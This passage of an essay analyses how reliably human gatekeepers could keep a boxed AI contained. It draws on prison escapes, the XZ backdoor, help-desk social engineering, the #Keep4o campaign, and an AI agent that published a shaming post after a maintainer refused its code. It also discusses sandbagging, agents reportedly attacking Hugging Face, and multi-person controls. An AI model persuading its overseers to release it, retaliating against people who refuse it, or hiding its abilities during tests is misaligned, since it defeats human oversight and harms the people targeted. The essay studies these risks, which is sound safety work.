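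Even the trend depends on what people count. Martin (2025), in *Surge in prison officers investigated over inappropriate relationships with inmates* in The Independent, reported that the number of officers under investigation had almost tripled in five years, but the ministry's table shows little change.

The figures also don't fit the question well. The ministry calls a relationship inappropriate if it compromises a staff member's ability to do their job properly, which covers officers who exploit prisoners as well as officers whom prisoners have manipulated. The ministry doesn't record whether the prisoner was cleverer than the officer, and having a relationship with a prisoner is far less than helping one escape.

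Prisoners also keep meeting new guards. Martin's article quotes experts who warn that prisons are recruiting teenagers with no work experience. According to HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service, 8.9% of officers at these grades left in the latest year. A prisoner who fails to win over one officer can wait for another, and a boxed AI would have the same chance whenever its builders replaced the gatekeeper.

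### An escape with inside help

In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in Dannemora, New York. Joyce Mitchell, a prison employee, had smuggled in some of the tools they used, according to WAMC's *IG Report Finds Multiple Failings In Clinton Correctional Prison Break* (2016). Police shot Matt dead about three weeks later and recaptured Sweat.

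Mitchell worked with the two men in the prison's tailor shop. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) describes a romantic relationship and her promise to drive the getaway car. She later went to prison for her part in the escape.

Mitchell knew she was helping prisoners escape, so her case is closer to persuasion than to trickery. By the commenter's reasoning she should have refused, because she risked prison for two men who had no money and no freedom. But they could still offer her a relationship. People who judge a persuader by its wealth or power may therefore underestimate what it can offer.

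The escape also required many other people to neglect their jobs. WAMC's *Inspector General Releases Scathing Report On Prison Escape* (2016) describes the findings of the state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott. Officers at the front gate had failed to screen arriving employees. In March 2015, a search of Matt's cell, which measured only about 48 square feet, had missed a hole of about 18 by 14 inches in the rear wall. Staff should have made more than 400 checks during the hours Sweat spent outside his cell, any one of which would have ended the plan at once if done properly.

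Chance can't plausibly explain so many failures. If each of 400 checks had even a 1% chance of being done properly, independent of the others, there would be only about a 2% chance of all of them failing. Leahy Scott blamed a "culture of complacency", which would have weakened all the checks at once.

The prison then installed new cameras and metal detectors and inspected cells more thoroughly. Two years after the escape, another woman who worked in the tailor shop, Denise Prell, began a romantic relationship with a prisoner. BTPM reports that she smuggled in food and cash between May and September 2017 and used a false name to avoid discovery. An officer noticed her behaving strangely, and police arrested her. She pleaded guilty to 23 counts of official misconduct and one of sexual abuse.

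Prell must have known about Mitchell's case, since the corrections department had chosen her to advise the actress who was playing Mitchell in a television series. She did something similar despite knowing in detail how her colleague had gone wrong, and it went no further because an officer noticed her. Leahy Scott recommended more training for civilian staff on manipulation by inmates, more cameras, and a clearer view of the tailor shops.

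### A maintainer and a patient stranger

A software maintainer decides which changes go into a program. As an unpaid hobby, Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression tools that many Linux systems include. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful changes. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces what followed, mostly from public messages.

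By June 2022, other correspondents were complaining about slow progress and calling for a new maintainer. Collin objected that he hadn't lost interest, but said that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited what he could do. Three weeks later, he described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". By the end of the year Tan could change the code directly, and a co-maintainer didn't need anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

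In February 2024, Tan hid a backdoor in the software. It would have let an attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. The people who had pressured Collin in 2022 were probably invented.

Of these cases, Collin's decision is the most like a gatekeeper's decision to release an AI. He knowingly and voluntarily gave Tan control, but he was wrong about who Tan was. He had seen months of good work, which a patient attacker would supply as readily as an honest volunteer. Builders who planned to release an AI after a long period of good behaviour would be relying on the same kind of evidence, and would need a reason to think a dangerous AI couldn't produce it.

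Collin had less reason to be suspicious than a gatekeeper would. Nobody had told him that Tan might be dangerous, and volunteer projects depend on finding capable people to take over. He was also short of time and help, whereas a laboratory could and should give its gatekeeper reasonable hours and colleagues to consult.

The programmer Andres Freund, who wasn't guarding the project, reported the backdoor on 28 March 2024, almost five weeks after Tan had released the first version that contained it. Until then, anyone who looked at the project's history would have seen an overworked volunteer who had found a good successor. By the time Freund reported the backdoor, developers of another Linux component had made a change that would apparently have defeated the attack. The change was part of a routine effort to remove unnecessary connections between programs, so it would have worked even if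 everyone had kept trusting Tan.

### A help desk with a simple rule

Help-desk workers are minor gatekeepers of a company's computer systems because they can reset passwords. The American firm Clorox hired Cognizant to run its help desk. Clorox says in court documents, which The Record describes, that it had told Cognizant never to reset anyone's credentials without properly verifying their identity. On 11 August 2023, criminals phoned the help desk.

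Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes three partial transcripts in the lawsuit that allegedly show Cognizant support staff agreeing to reset passwords without checking who was calling. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow range of services, which it had performed reasonably. The transcripts come from Clorox's side of the dispute, so they may omit details that would help Cognizant.

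If the allegations are true, the staff thought they were helping a colleague, and nobody argued them out of their rule. That counts as trickery by the standards of the AI-box game. The case is still relevant to a gatekeeper who plans to refuse everything, because that plan also depends on a person applying a simple rule every time. Most callers to a help desk are employees who can't log in, and checks that almost never catch anyone are easy to skip. The anti-phishing trials suggest that training may not help much. A gatekeeper who had spent a year passing on harmless answers from a boxed AI could become careless in the same way.

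### People who took an AI's side

In 2021, Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, began talking with LaMDA, the company's experimental chatbot system, to find out whether it produced discriminatory language. Over months of conversation, he came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, and he argued that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. Google reviewed his evidence and rejected his conclusion, as did most researchers who commented publicly. In June 2022 he made his case in the press and published an edited transcript of the conversations. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him the following month.

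Lemoine had no power to release LaMDA, and it didn't get out. But he was an insider whose job was to test the system, and he ended up defending its interests against his employer and losing his job over it. LaMDA was also much weaker than the models that have since out-argued champion debaters, and it may not have been trying to recruit him.

Blake Lemoine said he believed LaMDA was sentient because of his religious convictions. They made him sympathetic to the machine, unlike those of the religious woman in the half-remembered series of AI-box games. Builders who wanted to choose gatekeepers by their beliefs would need to know what those beliefs implied about an AI that seemed to be a person.

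Other people at Google talked with LaMDA and did not reach Lemoine's conclusion. But many people defended a later model, GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, users campaigned for its return under the slogan #Keep4o. A Japanese user whose comment appears in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had found it "like a friend of my heart" and begged for the choice to use it again. OpenAI gave in at first and restored GPT-4o for paying users, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), but in early 2026 it announced that developers would lose access to the model that February.

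Researchers disagree about what drove the campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats it as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model could do less, which seems too simple. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of attachment, such as companionship, in 402 of 1,482 posts, or about 27%. Other users had reason to complain because they had spent a lot of time adapting their work to GPT-4o and then lost it without warning. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) likewise found users debating notice periods, replacement options and how much power a provider should have over such changes.

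Still, 27% is a large minority. One researcher warned that a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement, and regarded the attachment itself as a safety problem. This can happen even if the model has no desire to survive and never asks anyone for help.

The campaign also exposes a weakness in trying to protect the decision by leaving it to people who never read the AI's messages. Customers who were attached to GPT-4o put pressure on OpenAI's managers, whether or not the managers felt attached to it themselves. If many people found a boxed AI's answers useful or comforting, they might campaign for its release, and whoever controlled that release would have to withstand them. OpenAI's dispute, though, was over withdrawing a product already on sale, and the company had commercial reasons to please its customers. A laboratory that believed its AI was dangerous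 would have a better reason to ignore a campaign.

### Two maintainers who refused

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he turned down a code change from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online without step-by-step instructions. According to PC Gamer, the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about him. The post accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*).

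In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the 1,100-word post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. He still refused, and he spent hours that day writing a public reply.

He considered himself unusually well prepared, and wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready." He had recognised that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't have to worry that an obsessive person might come after him. He had also experimented with similar software, had already removed his personal information from data brokers, and had the time to respond.

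The refusal was fairly easy to defend. Shambaugh was applying a rule about who could contribute, so he didn't have to show that anything was wrong with the code. He also had little to gain by giving in, since the change would have improved performance only slightly. The attack was public, so he could answer it and others could take his side. A gatekeeper alone with an AI might have none of these advantages.

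It is less clear how far the agent acted on its own. It was active for 59 hours, day and night, and published the post eight hours in, which Shambaugh took as good evidence of autonomy. He couldn't tell at first whether its operator had told it to retaliate. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a later post by Shambaugh, the operator came forward anonymously and described supervising it very little. Whatever its instructions were, the agent put pressure on Shambaugh after he refused it, and he did not give in.

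The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 that another maintainer had refused malicious code from an AI agent during one of AISI's tests. However, AISI's *Incident Report* calls the margin between failure and success "narrow" in several cases.

In several other incidents that year, AI agents reached outside systems without persuading anyone. OpenAI, for example, concluded that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Even a gatekeeper who refuses every request can't prevent this kind of failure, because the agents don't request access.

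### Why the cases give no failure rate

Mitchell, Prell and Collin all gave in while doing real jobs, and two of them knew they could go to prison for it. So real responsibility and the threat of punishment don't make everyone resist. The two maintainers show that people can also refuse an AI that presses them, at least if it is no more capable than those of 2026.

Nobody can work out how often gatekeepers fail by counting these cases, because the total number of attempts is unknown. Maintainers turn down bad code every day, and help-desk workers turn away callers who can't prove who they are, but hardly anyone writes about it. Shambaugh's refusal would have been just as obscure if the agent had accepted it quietly.

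Many failures never come to light either. If Freund hadn't found the backdoor, people might still think Collin had chosen his successor well. Prell smuggled goods for months before an officer noticed, and other staff may have done the same undetected. Missing refusals make gatekeepers look less reliable than they are, and missing failures have the opposite effect. Nobody knows how large either omission is, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

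The prison figures come closest to a rate because the number of officers is known. But they count the officers who were caught, not how often prisoners approached officers, so they don't distinguish an officer whom no prisoner has ever approached from one who has refused twenty times.

How long each persuader had may matter more than how many gatekeepers gave in. Prell's relationship with the prisoner lasted about four months, Collin had dealt with Tan for about eight months when he called Tan practically a co-maintainer, and Lemoine had talked with LaMDA for months before he went public. The maintainers who refused had only just met the agents they were dealing with. The help-desk workers are an exception, since they allegedly gave in within a single phone call, and there are too few cases to establish a pattern. But a boxed AI would probably talk with its gatekeeper for months, far longer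 than any of the games or experiments lasted.

A laboratory with a boxed AI could keep better records than prisons and help desks do. It could log every request for release and the gatekeeper's answer, including refusals. It would also notice a release more easily than a prison notices smuggling. Smaller concessions, such as skipping a check or starting to argue the AI's case to colleagues, would be harder to spot, and in the prison and at Google such concessions came first.

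## From one person's refusal to a safety measure

A laboratory that logged every refusal and release would eventually learn how often its gatekeepers fail. It would then have to decide what failure rate it could accept, which depends on how many conversations the gatekeepers hold.

Suppose a gatekeeper releases the AI once in 1,000 conversations on average. The chance of no release in 1,000 conversations is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. A gatekeeper who held ten conversations each working day would reach 1,000 in about five months. To limit the chance of a release over 1,000 conversations to 1%, the laboratory would need a gatekeeper who releases the AI about once in 100,000 conversations.

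### How many refusals would be enough

Statisticians use a shortcut called the "rule of three" to judge a record that contains no failures. If each conversation has the same independent chance p of ending in release, then n conversations all end in refusal with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would have made it less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies:

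(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So it would have taken about 300 refusals in a row in the AI-box games to show a failure rate below 1%. If one of the tests ends in a release, the laboratory needs about 470 tests to support the same conclusion.

A 1% failure rate would be far too high for regular use. Showing that a gatekeeper fails less than once in 100,000 conversations would take 300,000 refusals in a row. If each test lasted two hours, like an AI-box game, the testing would take 300 people a year of full-time work.

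Even then, the result would hold only for persuaders like those in the tests. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies, with more than 10,000 participants, in which researchers told an AI to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. The AI was least effective on health topics, and success in one domain didn't predict success in another. A gatekeeper who has resisted an AI on investments may therefore not resist it when it argues for its own release. The count of refusals also restarts with each new model, because the old refusals are evidence about a weaker persuader.

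The boxed AI might also hold back during tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous AI capabilities, calls this "sandbagging" and tells testers who can't overcome it to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. A laboratory that tested its gatekeeper against a sandbagging AI could record 300 refusals without learning whether the gatekeeper can resist the AI's full effort.

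### A target that nobody could confirm by testing

Designers of nuclear weapons work to much stricter targets. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives the signals to enable and arm it must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. For a credible accident, such as a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. By the rule of three, confirming the one-in-a-billion limit through trials alone would take three billion weapon lifetimes without a detonation.

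Engineers rely on the weapon's design instead. They put a barrier around the parts needed for a detonation and control access with two switches called stronglinks. Each stronglink opens only when it receives its own complicated pattern of electrical pulses, which lightning or static is extremely unlikely to imitate. If two barriers were independent and each failed once in about 32,000 lifetimes, both would fail in about one lifetime in a billion. Engineers could confirm each barrier's rate with fewer than 100,000 trials.

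This reasoning is much less convincing for gatekeepers, because an AI, unlike lightning, might search for the right pattern. One stronglink also requires a pattern that shows human intent. The weapon can't store that pattern, so a person has to enter it. If a gatekeeper will open the box once convinced that the AI is safe, that conviction in effect serves as the pattern, and the AI can produce it from inside the box.

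Nuclear weapons also contain "weaklinks", parts that fail under less heat or shock than the stronglinks can withstand, which leaves the weapon unable to detonate. A laboratory could apply the same principle by suspending the conversation and replacing the gatekeeper whenever the gatekeeper asked to release the AI. This would block some well-founded requests, but a gatekeeper who had begun to give in would make the AI harder to release.

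### Three gatekeepers instead of one

A laboratory could require several people to agree before anyone releases the AI. Suppose three people must all say yes, and each wrongly says yes 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three wrongly say yes is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

Now suppose that in 1% of cases the same argument persuades all three. The joint failure rate is then about 1%, roughly eighty times higher than if their errors were independent, and adding people hardly reduces it. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. In both columns of the table, each person is wrong 5% of the time overall.

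| People who must all agree | Chance of a wrongful release if errors are independent | Chance if one argument moves everyone in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

Over 100 conversations, three independent gatekeepers would have about a 1.2% chance of a wrongful release. With the shared weakness, the chance would be about 64%.

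Nobody has measured how often one argument would persuade a whole committee, so the 1% is only an illustration. The true figure may be higher for several reasons. All three people face the same AI, and if it knows it needs three votes, it has a reason to look for an argument that works on all of them. The laboratory has probably hired people with similar backgrounds and trained them the same way. They may also discuss the case, so the first to be convinced can help persuade the other two.

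People may also be less careful when they know others are checking too. If sharing the decision raised each person's error rate from 5% to 15%, three independent gatekeepers would fail together 0.34% of the time, about 27 times as often as at 5%. The hundreds of missed checks at the Clinton prison are a reason not to assume that each person stays alert.

A committee that must agree unanimously can delay the release of a safe AI. If each of the three members would correctly approve its release 90% of the time, independently, all three would approve it only 73% of the time. The laboratory may accept that delay, since a wrongful refusal is usually easier to correct than a wrongful release.

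### What the two-person rule stops

The best-known rule of this kind governs access to nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines it as a way to ensure that no one person has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. At least two cleared people who understand the task must be present during any authorised access to a weapon, and each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised action by the other.

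The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls the areas where the rule applies "no-lone zones". If a person alone in one has an opportunity to tamper with a weapon, the unit must report a violation, even if no tampering took place. Two people who hold only interim certification can't form a team. Those who control entry to the zone can't team up with people inside it, which keeps the person at the door separate from the people doing the work.

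The rule therefore deals with one person's mistake or bad intentions. It would stop a gatekeeper who had become convinced that the AI deserved its freedom, but not if the AI had also convinced their colleague.

The second person also has an easier job in a nuclear unit. A written procedure specifies the correct actions, so an observer can spot a departure from it without judging whether the departure is wise. But releasing a boxed AI might be a permitted action, and whether it is correct would depend on the same judgement the AI has been trying to influence.

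The armed forces combine the rule with other safeguards. The Department of Defense screens people for these jobs with a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview, and supervisors keep re-evaluating them afterwards. A missile crew also needs a launch code from outside, so two members who agreed to launch without authority would still lack it. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) calls for layers of security, personnel measures, procedures and weapon design.

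All these layers guard against unauthorised use. The same instruction makes the President the sole authority for using US nuclear weapons, and the two-person teams exist partly to stop anyone else from using them. Similarly, two-person control of an AI would not protect against a mistaken decision by the person in charge. If the AI persuaded a laboratory director who could order its release, a well-trained team of gatekeepers would carry out the order.

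### What the EU's oversight rule asks of people

The AI Act's rule on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to ignore or reverse a system's output and stop the system safely. The article particularly emphasises oversight for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied, so oversight supplements those requirements rather than replacing them.

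Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. Awareness probably helps, as it did in the experiments with warnings, but it doesn't eliminate the bias. Article 14 sets no limit on how often an overseer may fail. Automation bias is also only part of the problem with a boxed AI, because a gatekeeper may distrust the machine, read its case carefully and still find it convincing.

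The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. A user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the law treats it as disproportionate. Separate verification keeps one checker from copying the other, but a close resemblance between two strangers can still mislead both. The text of 27 July 2026, which includes the recent Digital Omnibus amendments to the Act, marks no change to Article 14.

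### How AI companies classify persuasion

An earlier version of OpenAI's framework, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rated a model "Critical" for persuasion if its content could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that went against their interests. A laboratory could hardly rely on a gatekeeper to keep refusing to release such a model.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The company said the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and moved it to other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning.

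This decision is easier to defend for election propaganda than for a gatekeeper. Propaganda usually spreads over weeks, and other people can answer it. Persuading one gatekeeper does little damage in itself, but if that person then releases a dangerous AI, the damage could be immediate and irreversible. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but did not think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

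The framework still covers some of the danger to gatekeepers under other names. OpenAI continues to study whether models can carry out long attacks on their own, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed", and whether they can undermine the safeguards around them. These research categories have no thresholds of their own. But if a model has dangerous capabilities in a tracked area, the company's case for its safeguards must hold up against any ability the model has to undermine them.

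OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about its legal obligations, brings persuasion back as "harmful manipulation", which covers influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing a model beforehand. Such monitoring would come too late for a gatekeeper, who talks with the AI before anyone has released it.

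Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its own threshold for harmful manipulation that September. Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. The company also describes this threshold as exploratory.

That wording does not clearly cover a persuaded gatekeeper, because Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to harm others. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, and a boxed AI would still be inside the company. It also argues against the most expensive security measures, partly because manipulation does harm slowly and society can defend itself. Neither reason applies to a gatekeeper who can open the box in a moment and talks to the AI alone.

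The framework deals separately with models that might undermine human control. The relevant level depends on whether a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight. This level does apply to high-risk use inside the company, but persuasion doesn't fit neatly here either. An AI that persuades its gatekeeper hasn't hidden from oversight, because the gatekeeper has seen the request and approved it.

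The two companies are therefore measuring some of the abilities that would matter for containment, but neither sets a threshold for how often a model can persuade its gatekeeper, or anything like the nuclear designers' numerical target for failure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

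### The gatekeeper as one layer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential 2014 book on superintelligence, treats confinement as a supplement to alignment, which means giving an AI goals compatible with human survival. On this view, a laboratory should do all it can to build an AI without harmful goals, and keep a gatekeeper in case that effort fails.

Company practice is broadly similar. The arguments OpenAI would accept for the safety of a potentially misaligned model include that it shares human values, that it lacks the access needed to do harm, and that people and other AI systems oversee it reliably. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment together.

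One reason to layer safeguards is that a gatekeeper far too unreliable to be the only safeguard can still remove most of the remaining risk. If alignment work leaves a 1% chance that the AI wants to escape and do harm, and a gatekeeper would refuse such an AI 90% of the time, the chance of a harmful release falls from 1% to 0.1%.

But the 90% must be the refusal rate against an AI that is trying to get out. An AI that can hide its aims throughout training may also be unusually good at persuasion, so both layers could fail because of the same ability. If such an AI would persuade the gatekeeper 80% of the time, the risk falls only from 1% to 0.8%.

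A gatekeeper could increase the overall risk by making builders less careful elsewhere. If they felt safe enough to accept a 5% chance of a hostile AI instead of 1%, and that AI would persuade the gatekeeper 80% of the time, the overall risk would be 4%, compared with 1% if they had kept the better alignment and used no gatekeeper. Supporters of layered safety measures can fairly reply that this is an argument against complacency rather than gatekeepers, but builders would then have to judge every other layer as if the gatekeeper were not there.

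### Taking the decision away from the conversation

Another position is that whoever talks with the AI should have no say in its release. Chalmers came close to this when he advised researchers to observe early systems without communicating with them. Companies already separate the people who work with a model from those who approve its deployment. At OpenAI, an advisory group reviews reports and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee provides oversight. At Google DeepMind, a governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before external deployment. However, these are ordinary arrangements for corporate decisions, and the executives may well use the model themselves.

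Adding an approver who never talks to the AI helps mainly because the AI can't adapt its arguments to that person. Suppose a release needs both a request from the person in the conversation and approval from someone who sees only test results. If the first wrongly requests a release 5% of the time, the second wrongly approves 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, a wrongful release happens 0.05% of the time.

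The weak point is the assumption that the two people judge independently. If the person in the conversation also chooses the tests or writes the report, their conviction reaches the decision-maker looking like neutral evidence. If the decision-maker approved half of the requests that came from a persuaded colleague, the joint rate would rise to 2.5%. Outside pressure can also reach the decision-maker, as when GPT-4o's users campaigned for its return. Executives also have commercial reasons to want a release, even without persuasion from an AI. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that company's rules, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

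Taking away the gatekeeper's power to release the AI still seems better, because the AI then has to influence a second person through evidence that others can inspect. But without a test that a dangerous AI can't fake, that person, who hasn't heard the AI's arguments, will still be guessing whether it is safe to release.

### Not building an AI that needs a guard

Some people conclude that nobody should build the system. Yudkowsky now holds this view about superintelligence, and in a 2025 book he and Nate Soares called for an international halt to its development. On this view, the main mistake of a laboratory that depends on someone refusing to open a box was to build the system. One failure might be irreversible, and no realistic number of tests could show that the gatekeeper was dependable enough.

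OpenAI has adopted a conditional version of the idea. If a model reaches the Critical level in a tracked area, the company's framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached this level in cybersecurity. It later confirmed the classification and released the model with restrictions. The halt ends when the company is satisfied with its own safeguards, and people who oppose building such systems doubt that a company can reliably judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

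The most common objection is that if one cautious developer holds back, others will go ahead anyway. Chalmers had the same worry about never releasing a benign AI. OpenAI's rules already allow it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and that OpenAI remains more protective than the rival. Supporters of a halt see this competitive pressure as the reason for an international agreement, but they would need a way to verify compliance.

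Halting would also mean losing whatever good the AI could have done, including the cures and discoveries that make people want to talk to it. How much that loss matters depends on how likely the AI is to be dangerous, and the two sides disagree about that more than they disagree about gatekeepers.

It is also hard to decide which systems to leave unbuilt. Developers usually measure a model's abilities after training it, and OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound because better techniques may reveal greater abilities. A laboratory could therefore discover that an AI needed a guard only after building it. To avoid this, a ban would have to apply earlier, perhaps by limiting the computing power used in training, and would sometimes block AIs that would have been harmless.
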